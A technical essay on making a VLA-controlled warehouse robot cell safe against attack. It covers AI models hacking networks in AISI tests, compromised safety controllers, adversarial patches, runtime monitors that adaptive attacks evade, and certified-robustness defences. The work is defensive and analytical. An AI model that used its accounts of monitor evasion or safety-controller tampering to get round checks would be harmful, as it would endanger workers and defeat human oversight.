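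The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested that kind of assumption with Zero Energy, a simulated company network. In AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (1 December 2026), AI models had to find their own way through the network, whose design had passed a security review and contained no deliberately planted weakness. GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in all 12 attempts without human help, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's blog post *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* gives the median cost as $168.

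That attacker doesn't fit any of the security level definitions. Spending $168 counts as "few resources", which points to SL 2, but finding and exploiting an unplanned route through a reviewed network counts as "sophisticated means", which belongs to SL 3 and SL 4. The attacker also no longer needs high motivation if a machine can do the work in an afternoon.

The test was in some ways easier than a real break-in because AISI switched off the model's safeguards against misuse, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Zero Energy also imitates an office network, so it doesn't directly test the "skills specific to industrial control" in SL 3. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, provides some evidence on those skills. It was the first model to complete AISI's simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts,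 as reported in Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Tests on real products gave more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular had the model look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 39 per cent of the challenges rated hard, compared with 17 per cent for its predecessor, and none in the top category. A well-made safety controller may be closer in difficulty to the top category than to an office server, but these tests did not include an attack on one.

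The safeguards are less reassuring than they look. Models with downloadable weights can run without the developer's supervision, and AISI found in 2026 that recent ones matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, anyone could download an equally capable model by about the middle of 2027. AISI cautions that its finding doesn't predict whether open models will keep up with the latest jumps.

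Industrial robots usually stay in service for many years. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI models could reliably finish was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate the length more than quadruples in ten months, and newer models have since beaten the trend. If the builder chose SL 2 in February based on who was likely to attack, that reasoning may no longer hold by December, even though every measure in the cell still works as specified. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, after the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now.

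Two choices keep the security levels valid for longer. exida recommends assigning them by the potential consequences of a successful attack in the zone, and the consequences of a disabled stop function are the same however easily attackers can acquire hacking skill. The builder can also prefer measures that hacking skill doesn't defeat. Software can't send a message back along a link that physically carries signals one way, or turn a key locked in a supervisor's safe. A skilled attacker may get past a password prompt or a firewall with a hidden flaw.

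### The parts of the safety case that depend on it

The printed card shows that IEC 62443 doesn't make the VLA model trustworthy, but the standard's defenders can reply that the picking cell's safety case never depended on that. It depends on the arm stopping, "whatever motion target" the model produces, and that claim fails if an intruder on the model's computer can reach the safety controller. Attackers have already compromised safety controllers in industrial plants. Zones and conduits let a reviewer inspect the claim by listing every path into the safety zone and what may pass along it.

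The update path also matters, because without a signature check at the policy zone, the warehouse has no good reason to believe that the cell runs the weights the supplier tested. Part 4-2 has component requirements that protect this path, including software integrity, support for updates and integrity of the start-up process.

The attacks that IEC 62443 can stop also spread furthest. A printed card affects one bin, while a swapped file on the supplier's cloud server could reach the whole fleet. The supplier's signing key is the weak point because it lies outside every zone that the picking cell's builder controls. The builder can only require its protection by contract and check that someone who steals it still can't change anything in the safety zone.

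## Relying on a safety function the learned policy cannot change

Suppose an attacker steals the supplier's signing key and loads their own weights into every picking cell in the warehouse. The safety case takes no safety credit for the VLA model and relies on a conventional safety function to limit whatever motion the model commands, so the attacker can do little more harm than an ordinary fault could.

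Safety engineers have no stronger reply to attacks on a learned policy than a safety function the policy cannot change. With one in place, the builder doesn't have to list every adversarial patch, odd string and backdoor, estimate how often anyone will use them, or reassess the model when its weights change. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) similarly argues that any check placed just before the motors can still stop a dangerous action after the defences on instructions, perception and planning have failed.

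The argument depends on three premises, any of which can be false: the safety function has its own sensors, the attacker cannot change its settings, and its limits cover every way the arm can hurt somebody.

### A distance that allows for any motion

Speed and separation monitoring stops the arm before it and a person can touch. The robot specification ISO/TS 15066 has a formula for the distance S at which the system must detect the person. At constant speeds it becomes

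S = v_h · (T_r + T_s) + v_r · T_r + B + C

Here v_h is the person's speed and v_r the arm's. T_r is the reaction time between detecting the person and starting to brake, T_s is the braking time and B is the distance the arm travels while braking. C is a margin for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach in before the scanner detects it.

In this example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second and an arm moves at 1.0 metres per second. The arm reacts in 0.1 seconds, then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to brake. The margins total 0.2 metres. The last column shows what happens if an attacker increases the reaction time to 0.5 seconds.

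| Part of the distance, in metres | Reaction time 0.1 s | Reaction time 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the arm has stopped | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| Arm moves before it starts to brake | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Margins | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 1.09 | 2.13 |

The formula assumes that the person walks straight at the arm while the arm moves straight at the person at full speed. Someone who controls the VLA model can't choose a worse direction, so the formula needs no information about the model. The formula does use the arm's speed, so the safety controller itself has to enforce the limit of 1.0 metres per second.

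An attacker who wants to defeat the formula would do better to attack the reaction time. Many safety scanners let the integrator choose how many successive sweeps must detect an object before the scanner reacts, so that dust doesn't keep stopping the machine. At 25 sweeps per second, raising that number from 2 to 12 adds 0.4 seconds. If the zone still ends at 1.09 metres, the person and the arm close that gap in 0.42 seconds, and the arm hits the person at full speed before the brakes start.

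The walking speed is also an assumption. An attacker who sets off a false fire alarm may make people run past the arm at 3 metres per second, and at that speed the required distance is 1.65 metres.

### Limits on force

The builder can also let the arm touch people, provided that it can't hurt them. Under power and force limiting, sensors in the joints detect a contact and the arm stops before the force gets too high. According to Feng and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 tabulates the force, pressure and energy that human bodies can tolerate. It models a collision as a mass hitting a spring, so that the peak force is

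F = v · √(μ · k)

where v is the speed of impact, k is the stiffness of the body part, and μ combines the effective masses of the arm and the person. With the specification's values for a chest (40 kilograms and 25 newtons per millimetre) and an arm that counts as 13 kilograms with its load, μ is about 10 kilograms. The picking arm's full speed of 0.8 metres per second gives a blow of 400 newtons, above the limit of 280 for a brief impact on the chest. Its reduced speed of 0.25 gives 125 newtons.

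This limit depends slightly on the policy, because the VLA model determines what the arm picks up. A casting 10 kilograms heavier than planned would raise the force by about a fifth. The builder therefore needs a gripper that can't lift such a casting, or a weight limit that the safety controller enforces.

### Simplex and control barrier functions

Control engineers have a more general version of this idea that also covers machines that can't simply stop. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software while a system was running. An advanced controller that isn't fully trusted normally runs the system, with a simple, verifiable controller as backup. A small piece of decision logic switches to the backup when the system nears a state from which the simple controller could not recover.

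Separation monitoring, as in the example above, is in effect a Simplex architecture whose simple controller only brakes. The engineer works backwards to find the switching point. Once braking starts, the person covers another 0.48 metres and the arm another 0.15, so with the margins the simple controller needs a gap of at least 0.83 metres to prevent contact. During the reaction time of 0.1 seconds the gap may shrink by another 0.26 metres, whatever the advanced controller does, so the logic has to switch at 1.09 metres.

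A control barrier function doesn't hand over control. It corrects the policy's commands, and usually by as little as possible. The engineer writes the state of the system as x, the command as u and the system's motion as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, then picks a function h that is positive or zero in every safe state and negative in every unsafe one. A command is acceptable if

∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α · h(x)

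The left side is the rate at which h changes under the command. The condition limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h nears zero. A larger positive constant α allows a faster fall. If every command meets the condition, h stays at or above h(0) · e^(−αt), so it never becomes negative. At each step, a filter replaces the policy's command with the nearest one that meets the condition.

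Suppose the arm must stay at least half a metre from a person, so that h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance between them in metres, and let α be 2 per second. If the person stands still, the arm may approach at up to 1.0 metre per second from a metre away, 0.5 from 75 centimetres and 0.1 from 55. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the arm may stand still as long as they are at least 1.3 metres apart. At one metre it would have to back away at 0.6 metres per second or faster. An arm bolted to the floor soon runs out of room to do so, and the guarantee then no longer holds because no available command meets the condition.

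So barrier functions seem better suited to keeping the arm away from fixed objects, such as the bin rims, than to replacing the stop. They also inherit any error in x, so if an attacker hides the person from the filter, its guarantee applies to a scene without that person.

### Sensors of its own

That weakness is easy to build in by accident. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) puts a barrier filter around a VLA model and tests it on a version of LIBERO with added safety scenarios. The filter must distinguish the target object, what the gripper may touch, and the obstacles. It gets this information from the VLA model's own attention, meaning the parts of the image the model weighs most heavily, and a lightweight tracker keeps it up to date. This avoids running a second large vision model at every step.

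A safety filter that the learned policy cannot change is a sensible way to avoid ordinary collisions, but it doesn't bound the behavior of an attacked policy. A patch that draws the model's attention to a worker's glove might also make the glove the target, and the filter would then let the gripper close on it, even if the filter itself had not been attacked.

The picking cell does better because its laser scanner shares nothing with the cameras over the bins, so a printed card can't fool both. But the scanner measures distance by timing reflected light, and an attacker can aim light at it too. Feng and colleagues list spoofing of such sensors as a known way to impair obstacle detection, and the scanner's PL d rating doesn't cover spoofing. Spoofing a scanner in a busy warehouse is harder than leaving a card, because it takes equipment and a line of sight. A builder who worries about it could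 add a pressure mat or a radar sensor.

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robots that use AI, warns that redundant parts may share software, communication, calibration or power. In the picking cell, the separate sensors share the engineering laptop.

### Attackers who reached the safety system

The premise that nobody can change the safety function has failed in practice. In June and again in August 2017, intruders used malware called Triton to attack the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. Like the picking cell's safety controllers, these are meant to shut the process down when it becomes dangerous. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes how the intruders moved from the office network through the plant network to the safety system, then changed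 the controllers' firmware in memory. The United States attributes the attack to a Russian government research institute.

Triton gave the intruders complete remote control of the controllers, so they could have let the plant run into a dangerous state with nothing left to stop it. By luck, bugs in the malware caused several controllers to detect an anomaly and shut the plant down, and investigators looking into the shutdown found the intruders.

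Two ordinary lapses had helped the attackers. According to Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident*, the controller's key switch was in "program mode", which allows changes, and the safety system was connected to the operations network, against normal practice. The maker, Schneider Electric, fixed the flaw in June 2018, but in 2022 the FBI was still warning that plants were running the old versions. The FBI recommends a one-way link for data leaving the safety system, regular audits of the physical keys, and an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode. It also recommends connecting engineering workstations only to the safety network, so a builder who follows this advice will not use the picking cell's laptop for email.

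Robots have had the same problem on a smaller scale. In June 2020, the security company Alias Robotics published *RVD#2558* (2020), which describes a flaw in the mobile transport robots of the Danish maker MiR. Laser scanners on these robots send signals to a safety controller, which cuts the motor power when something is too close. The controller still had its factory password, which is printed in manuals. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* explains that the robot also ran its own wireless network with a default password. Anyone nearby could join the network, download the safety program, change it and load it back. An attacker could thus make the robot detect obstacles without stopping for them, and could also disable the emergency stop.

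Such a change is hard to notice because the robot still navigates normally using the same scanners. NVD's *CVE-2020-10276*, the entry in the US vulnerability database, notes that the flaw is hard to detect before something happens. The builder of the picking cell could require somebody to trip the scanner at the start of every shift and check that the arm stops. That would expose a crude change, but an attacker could write one that takes effect only after the test.

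Since June 2020, MiR has shipped each robot with a unique safety controller password printed on a sheet. MiR's *PSA-007* (2021) asks owners of older robots to change the password. *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, warns that exploits for flaws in these robots are public. The security of the safety controller on an unknown number of older robots therefore depends on whether the owner changed the password.

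The best-known study of industrial arms is *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*, by Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues (2017). It says a robot must sense its surroundings precisely, execute its control logic correctly and keep operators safe. By exploiting software vulnerabilities in a real controller, an attacker could subvert these requirements. The team's white paper, *Rogue Robots*, reports that the manufacturer ABB welcomed the team's suggestions and began work on a response for its current products. But a follow-up, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, reports that many factory machines come from a time when designers trusted every device on the network, and that their owners can't replace them promptly.

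The rules have improved since 2017, with ISO 10218 now covering cyber threats, but similar flaws still turn up. In 2026, Universal Robots disclosed that anyone who could reach one network port on its arms' controllers could run commands without a password. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and version 5.25.1 of the software fixes it. In the picking cell, such a flaw in the motion controller would let an intruder move the arm at will. The stop function protects against this as long as it runs on separate hardware.

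Attackers have also become less selective. Trend Micro judged that Triton was not a scalable attack, since its makers must have studied one controller closely. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), written with other US agencies, describes a campaign against at least three brands of controller. The intruders connected over the internet using the manufacturers' own programming software. At one site they left the program's ordinary functions intact and overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. Some of their changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a system could become unsafe without its operators knowing.

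These attacks hit utilities and public facilities, and many of the controllers probably had no safety rating. But attackers had again reached controllers that nobody should have been able to reach. Analysts were still studying the campaign on 30 November 2026, when the security company Palo Alto Networks published Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) reports a separate warning, issued in August, about attackers who generate their exploit scripts with AI.

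None of this refutes the picking cell's safety case. The intruders at the petrochemical plant and on the MiR robots got in through a network connection or a default password, and the cell's builder has removed both, using a key switch and restricted conduits around the safety zone. But the incidents do show that the claim "the safety controller is separate" needs evidence. A test team has to start on the VLA model's computer and try to reach the controller, and somebody has to check the claim again after every change to the cell.

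### Harm at a safe speed and distance

Even an untouched safety function prevents only the harm it was designed to prevent. In the picking cell, that harm is a moving arm striking a person. But the VLA model can pick up whatever is within reach, and some objects are dangerous however slowly the arm moves them.

A force of 125 newtons is within the limit when a padded gripper spreads it over 10 square centimetres, but the pressure is 500 times higher when a knife's edge puts the same force on 2 square millimetres. Stopping the knife-holding arm that Huang and colleagues attacked would have prevented it from stabbing anyone, but would have left the blade at chest height in front of somebody walking at 1.6 metres per second.

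Hot liquids are worse, because the stop itself can cause harm. An arm that brakes from 1.0 metre per second in 0.3 seconds tilts the surface of the liquid it carries by about 19 degrees. In a mug 8 centimetres wide, this raises the coffee 1.4 centimetres at the rim, not counting sloshing. Coffee that leaves the mug at 1.0 metre per second from a height of one metre lands about 45 centimetres further on, but under the formula, a person may be only the 20-centimetre margin away when the arm stops. An attacker in a kitchen could exploit this without tampering with the model, by pushing a box into the scanner's zone just as the arm passes with a full mug.

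Cutting the power may also make a gripper drop its load if it holds parts by vacuum or an electromagnet. A 4-kilogram casting that falls one metre lands with about 39 joules, roughly 25 times the energy of a chest impact at the 280-newton limit. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes from cases like this that no response is safe for every robot. Stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or, as with the trapped hand, touching somebody.

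An attacked model could also cause harm when nobody is near the arm. It could pack a cracked casting into an order of brake parts, and no scanner would react. According to the same survey, dependable control can't determine whether an objective is appropriate.

The builder can deal with most of these hazards without trusting the model, largely through mechanical measures: a gripper that closes by spring force and opens only under power, lids on anything hot, a limit on how hard the arm brakes when it carries liquid, and no blades within reach. The braking limit lengthens T_s and B, so the protective distance has to grow too. Somebody has to inspect the parts afterwards to catch the cracked casting. Each measure also limits the jobs the arm can do.

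### Monitors that watch the model

Some researchers try to catch dangerous commands without such limits. They add a runtime monitor, a program that checks each action of the VLA model, or the reasoning behind it, and blocks actions that look unsafe. A monitor could in principle recognize a knife or a full mug, which a scanner can't.

*WAtcher* (2026) is one of the latest examples. Before the robot acts, the system predicts what the cameras would see if it carried out the proposed action, and a trained checker judges the prediction. The table gives the checker's balanced accuracy in per cent, which is the average of the share of unsafe actions it blocks and the share of safe ones it lets through. It also gives the time needed to predict the result of one action.

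| What the checker sees | Time (ms) | Benchmark questions | The policy's own proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current images only | 0 | 92.0 | 80.2 |
| Future imagined by a separate model | 31 | 94.2 | 83.0 |
| Future imagined by the policy itself | 29 | 95.7 | 85.3 |
| True future, from the simulator | – | 97.9 | 89.9 |

The checker scores about ten points lower on the policy's proposals, which it would check in use, than on the benchmark. If its errors on the proposals split evenly between safe and unsafe actions, it misses about one unsafe action in seven, and a safety function with that failure rate would not meet SIL 1. Even when given the true future, the checker scores only 89.9.

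The researchers' preferred version also relies on the policy to predict the consequences of its own actions, so an attacker who has replaced the weights controls that prediction too. Using the separate model adds 2 milliseconds and lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, which seems a small sacrifice for independence.

An attacker who knows about the monitor is a harder test. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studies VLA models that write out a plan before they move, and tests a probe that looks for mismatches between plan and action. The paper reports the probe's AUC, which is the probability that it rates a random attacked case as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

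| Attack | AUC | Attacks caught when one clean case in ten sets off an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Another object's name swapped into the text | 0.996 | 100% |
| Text attack adapted to stay unnoticed | 0.493 | 6.7% |
| Text attack fully adapted to the probe | 0.259 | 1.3% |
| Image changed by up to 8 steps in 255 | 0.551 | 19% |

Against the fully adapted attack, the probe did worse than chance, rating the attacked case less suspicious than the clean one about three times out of four. A builder who saw only the first row would have thought the problem was solved. The probe also missed every image attack in the study, including much stronger ones, perhaps because an altered image can mislead the plan and the action in the same way.

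Monitors that check against physics may hold up better. *ActFovea* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether what the camera shows is consistent with how the arm has moved. When the arm swings left, the image from its wrist camera should shift to match, and an old image won't. With pictures pasted over part of the camera image, π0 completed 49.3 per cent of simulated tasks unaided and 90.3 per cent with the safeguard. When the researchers froze the camera image, the system stopped safely in every trial. That is useful against an attacker who plugs a replay device into the camera's cable. The results don't show how ActFovea would fare against images computed to agree with the arm's movements, which an attacker who can read the joint positions could try to produce.

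A monitor must also be fast. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that a collision may happen while a monitor is still diagnosing the problem. When a person and an arm approach each other at 2.6 metres per second, the gap between them closes by about 8 centimetres during the 29 milliseconds of *WAtcher*'s imagination, and by 2.6 metres if a large language model takes a second to respond.

The builder can add a monitor to make dangerous commands rarer, while giving it no more credit in the safety case than the VLA model gets. The stop function then has to act less often, and a worker startled by the arm is less likely to tape over the scanner.

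### Lost output and forced stops

These safety measures reduce the warehouse's output. Suppose a worker visits every ten minutes and each visit stops the arm for 30 seconds. The arm stays stopped for another 10 seconds while the worker steps out and confirms that the zone is clear. It also runs at 250 millimetres per second instead of 800 for 20 seconds while the worker walks up and away, which loses about 14 seconds of production. The total loss is 54 seconds in every 600, or 9 per cent of output.

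If the builder allows for an attacker lengthening the reaction time from 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, the distance grows from 1.09 to 2.13 metres, and the protected floor around an arm that reaches 0.9 metres grows from 12 to 29 square metres. If the larger zone includes part of an aisle where somebody passes once a minute, and each passage stops the arm for 15 seconds, the arm loses a quarter of its working time. Locking the scanner's settings and measuring the reaction time regularly costs much less than that lost production.

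Slowing the arm from 1.0 to 0.25 metres per second, with the same braking time, reduces the required distance only from 1.09 to about 0.90 metres, because most of it allows for the person's walking. Faster detection and braking reduce it more.

Monitors sometimes stop safe actions. If *WAtcher*'s errors on the policy's proposals split evenly, it would also reject about one safe action in seven. At the five motion targets a second assumed for the picking cell, that is one rejection every 1.4 seconds, and the arm would stutter unless the model could immediately offer a good alternative. A monitor that blocked every action would score perfectly on safety alone. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* asks researchers to report the safety gain together with clean task success, delay, how often the monitor intervenes and how often the robot recovers.

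All of these measures help the visitor who only wants to halt the warehouse. Pushing an empty box into the inner zone stops the arm until somebody walks over, removes the box and confirms that the zone is clear. If that takes a minute, ten boxes an hour reduce the cell's output by a sixth, even though the safety function works correctly each time. This is acceptable in the safety case because a stopped arm rarely injures anyone, but the warehouse manager may not accept it. A fence with an interlocked gate would keep the boxes out, but the workers would have to open the gate every ten minutes.

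## What robustness tests and proofs can show about a learned policy

Limits outside the learned policy don't prevent every dangerous motion. If a worker drops a can of spray lubricant into a bin of castings, neither the scanner nor a limit on the arm's working space stops the gripper from bursting the can. Until the builder finds a safeguard that does, the safety case must claim that the VLA model itself won't send the gripper to the can, even while somebody is attacking the model.

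Evidence of a policy's robustness could come from a team that attacks the model and counts the failures, or from a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated set.

### Defences for VLA models

A supplier would normally harden the model before anyone tests it, but simple image processing achieves little. Wang and colleagues computed a patch from only the start of a robot's movement, and tried compressing and blurring the camera images to defend against it. The attack still succeeded about 70 to 90 per cent of the time, much as before. Printed at 18 centimetres square, the patch cut a real robot's success rate from 72 to 12 per cent on one task and from 58 to 8 per cent on another.

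Newer defences do better. One is adversarial fine-tuning, which trains the model on attacked images. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) applies it to the visual encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into features. The training repeatedly computes a patch that misleads the encoder, then adjusts the encoder to resist it. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the weight changes from adversarial fine-tuning on two groups of tasks and added them to a model trained for other tasks. This protected the model almost as well as fine-tuning it directly. The method would suit the picking cell's supplier, who sends new weights every few weeks.

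*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* describes a defence that uses no extra training. It calculates from the joint sensors where the arm should appear in the image, compares this with where the model's visual features place it, and masks the image regions responsible if the two disagree. In *RECLAIM*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) look for regions that draw unusual attention from the model, try blurring or painting over them, and keep the edits that stop this.

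The table gives average task success (%) in LIBERO. The attacks and task groups differ between rows, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | Model | Clean, undefended | Clean, defended | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning (Zhang and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT | 95.2 | 94.5 | 16.1 | 90.7 |
| Fine-tuning carried over from other tasks (Zhang and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT | 95.2 | 94.8 | 16.1 | 87.4 |
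| Check on the arm's position | OpenVLA | 68.0 | 68.0 | 2.0 | 62.3 |
| Check on the arm's position | π0 | 92.0 | 91.8 | 21.3 | 89.3 |
| Editing suspicious regions (Zhu and colleagues) | OpenVLA | 68.8 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 52.9 |

Average clean scores barely change, but with the last defence the score on long tasks falls from 50 to 30 per cent. That defence also raises the mean time per decision from 265 to 549 milliseconds, mostly through pauses of almost six seconds at every twentieth step.

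Scores on real robots are lower. Zhang and colleagues ran π0 on four tasks with printed patches, with 100 trials for each task and condition. The policy succeeded in 68 per cent of trials without an attack and 20 per cent with one. Adversarial fine-tuning raised success under attack to 49 per cent. The position check did better on a single task, putting a toy duck in a bowl. The robot succeeded in 19 of 20 clean trials, 5 of 20 attacked trials without the check and 16 of 20 with it.

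All these figures count completed tasks, so even a perfect defence score wouldn't directly support the claim about the can.

### Attackers who allow for the defence

The attacks in the table used patches computed without taking the defence into account. A real attacker who learned of the defence would compute a new patch. Zhang and colleagues did this for the fine-tuned model, using 50,000 optimisation steps for each version. The table gives task success in per cent.

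| Task group | Undefended | Defended, old patch | Defended, new patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 22.2 | 96.2 | 85.4 |
| Long | 10.0 | 85.2 | 43.8 |

On the long tasks, the new patch removed more than half of what the defence had gained. Changing the kind of attack did even more damage. On the Goal tasks, a fine-tuned OpenVLA succeeded in 60.4 per cent of attempts against the kind of patch it had trained on, but in only 2.8 per cent against a patch that disrupts the model's attention. A different training method, SARF, held up against both, with success rates of 74.6 and 73.0 per cent. The study tested no third kind of attack, so it is unknown whether SARF would withstand one.

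Sometimes the adaptive attack fails. In the paper on the position check, the attacker had full knowledge of the detector and optimised the patch to minimise the detector's score while disrupting the robot. Giving the score little weight left the patch easy to detect, and giving it a lot of weight left the patch about as harmless as random noise. This is encouraging, but both adaptive attacks were variants of one existing method, tested against OpenVLA on one group of tasks, and another method might succeed. The paper also describes an attack the check could miss, one that changes how the model perceives an object but not how it perceives the arm. In the picking cell, that could be a sticker that makes the can look like a flange.

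A search that finds no failures is stronger evidence when the test team describes what it searched and shows that the search can find failures. For the picking cell, the team would record what the attacker knew, the size and positions of the patches, the number of optimisation steps and restarts, and the scenes. It would also run the same search on the undefended model. Zhang and colleagues' method passes that check because it brings the undefended model down to 10 per cent on the long tasks. If the method had failed there too, the builder would have learned only that the search was weak.

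Even a well-described search gives no upper bound unless it covers the whole set or samples it at random. Constraint C-2 limits the cell to a fixed list of instructions, so with 40 parts and 5 places the team can try all 200 instructions in a given scene. For card positions, the 3/n rule bounds the failure rate only when positions are random, and an attacker will look for the worst one.

### Randomized smoothing

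Certified robustness replaces the search for successful attacks with a proof that a model's output stays within bounds for every input change in a stated set. Randomized smoothing can provide such a proof for a large network because it needs only the network's outputs.

The method adds random noise to every pixel value, runs the model and records the answer. After many repetitions with fresh noise, the smoothed model returns the most frequent answer. Let pA be the probability of that answer, pB the probability of the runner-up and σ the standard deviation of the noise. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the result that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019: if pA is sufficiently larger than pB, the smoothed answer is the same for every image within a certain distance. That distance is the certified radius

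R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

The proof uses the fact that if an attacker changes the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy images also moves by d. When d is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds mostly overlap, so the model's answers can't change much. In the worst case, the probability of the top answer falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ) and that of the runner-up rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ). The radius is the distance at which these two probabilities are equal.

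With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is about 0.58. The table compares it with some changes to a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

| Change | Distance |
|---|---|
| Every pixel value moves by one step in 255 | 1.5 |
| One pixel turns from black to white | 1.7 |
| Every pixel value moves by four steps in 255, the limit in the FreezeVLA attack | 6.1 |
| A patch of 16 by 16 pixels changes by half the pixel range | 13.9 |

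All of them are outside the radius, and the small patch exceeds it by a factor of 24. Certifying against the patch at the same probabilities would require noise with a standard deviation of about 6, which is six times the range from black to white and would leave no recognisable image.

Nobody knows pA exactly either, so the usual approach, which *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies to a medical model, is to estimate it by sampling and use a lower bound that holds with high confidence. If 100 noisy runs all give the same answer, the builder can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38. With 10,000 agreeing runs, the radius is 0.80. At five images a second, 100 runs take 20 seconds. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples than usual can be used with little loss.

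They also sort a VLA model's outputs into classes, because smoothing requires counting how often each answer occurs and the model's motions seldom repeat exactly. The classes might be different robot commands, or harmful and harmless responses. For the picking cell, they could be "target within 10 centimetres of the can" and "target elsewhere". Their theory requires a bound on the error rate of whatever does the sorting.

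### Smoothing over a whole movement

A certificate for one image doesn't cover a pick that uses 200 images, because changing an early image changes how the arm moves, which alters every later image. The robot also can't repeat the whole pick 100 times and take a vote.

Policy smoothing adds noise once to each image as the arm works, and its guarantee concerns the probability of the final outcome. Suppose the noisy policy finishes without touching the can with probability p when nobody attacks. If the attacker's changes, combined over all images, amount to a distance of at most ε, the probability under attack is at least

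Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

The bound holds even if the attacker chooses each change after seeing what the arm has done so far. But ε limits the total change over the entire pick. Equal changes to 200 images add up to about 14 times the change to one, so a total of 0.58 allows 0.04 per image.

The guarantee also weakens quickly at the low failure probabilities that matter for safety. If the arm touches the can once in 10,000 picks without an attack and σ is 0.25, a total change of 0.25 raises the guaranteed upper limit on that rate to about 33 in 10,000.

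The noise added for smoothing also lowers performance. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) smoothed individual decisions of policies that steer several agents around each other. At a noise level of 0.10, the success rate without any attack fell to about 65 per cent for every policy tested. The paper therefore recommends running the policy without smoothing and treats the certificate as a check on how smoothly the policy responds. That is reasonable for research, but in a safety case the certificate would describe a controller that the robot isn't running.

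### Certificates against patches

A patch changes a few pixels a lot, so a better certificate limits the area of the change but not its content. *CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves this kind of robustness for VLA models. The attacker may replace all the pixels in one connected region anywhere in each camera image with any content, as long as the region fits inside a square of a given size.

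The defence uses a set of masks, each of which blanks out part of the image. The masks overlap so that at least one of them covers the attacker's region completely, wherever it is. The defence then works as follows:

1. Apply one mask and record the motion that the model proposes.
2. Keep that mask, add each mask in the set in turn as a second one, and record the motions again.
3. If all the motions from step 2 are close enough to the motion from step 1, execute that motion and mark it as certified.
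4. Otherwise start again with a different first mask.

One of the second masks must have covered the patch, although the defence doesn't identify which one. The executed motion is therefore close to one the model proposed with the patch covered. What counts as close enough depends on how much the motions vary between masks in clean episodes.

The table gives average results, in per cent, against patches in LIBERO. "Certified" is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the task and every decision passed the check.

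| Model | Success with the defence | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 |

On a real arm, with ten trials per condition, π0.5 succeeded in nine trials without a patch, four with a patch, and six with both the patch and the defence. Only three of those six successes were certified throughout.

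The certificate proves consistency but doesn't prove that the motion is safe. A mask that hides the patch may also hide a can or a glove next to it. The proof extends to completing the task only if we also assume that motions close to the patch-free ones always succeed. When no mask passes, the defence executes the best uncertified motion, but in the picking cell it should stop the arm instead.

The calculation is also slow. With 64 masks, one of the set sizes in the study, even an immediate pass takes 66 runs of the model, or 13 seconds at the cell's rate of five images a second. More computers working in parallel would shorten that.

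### Reachability analysis

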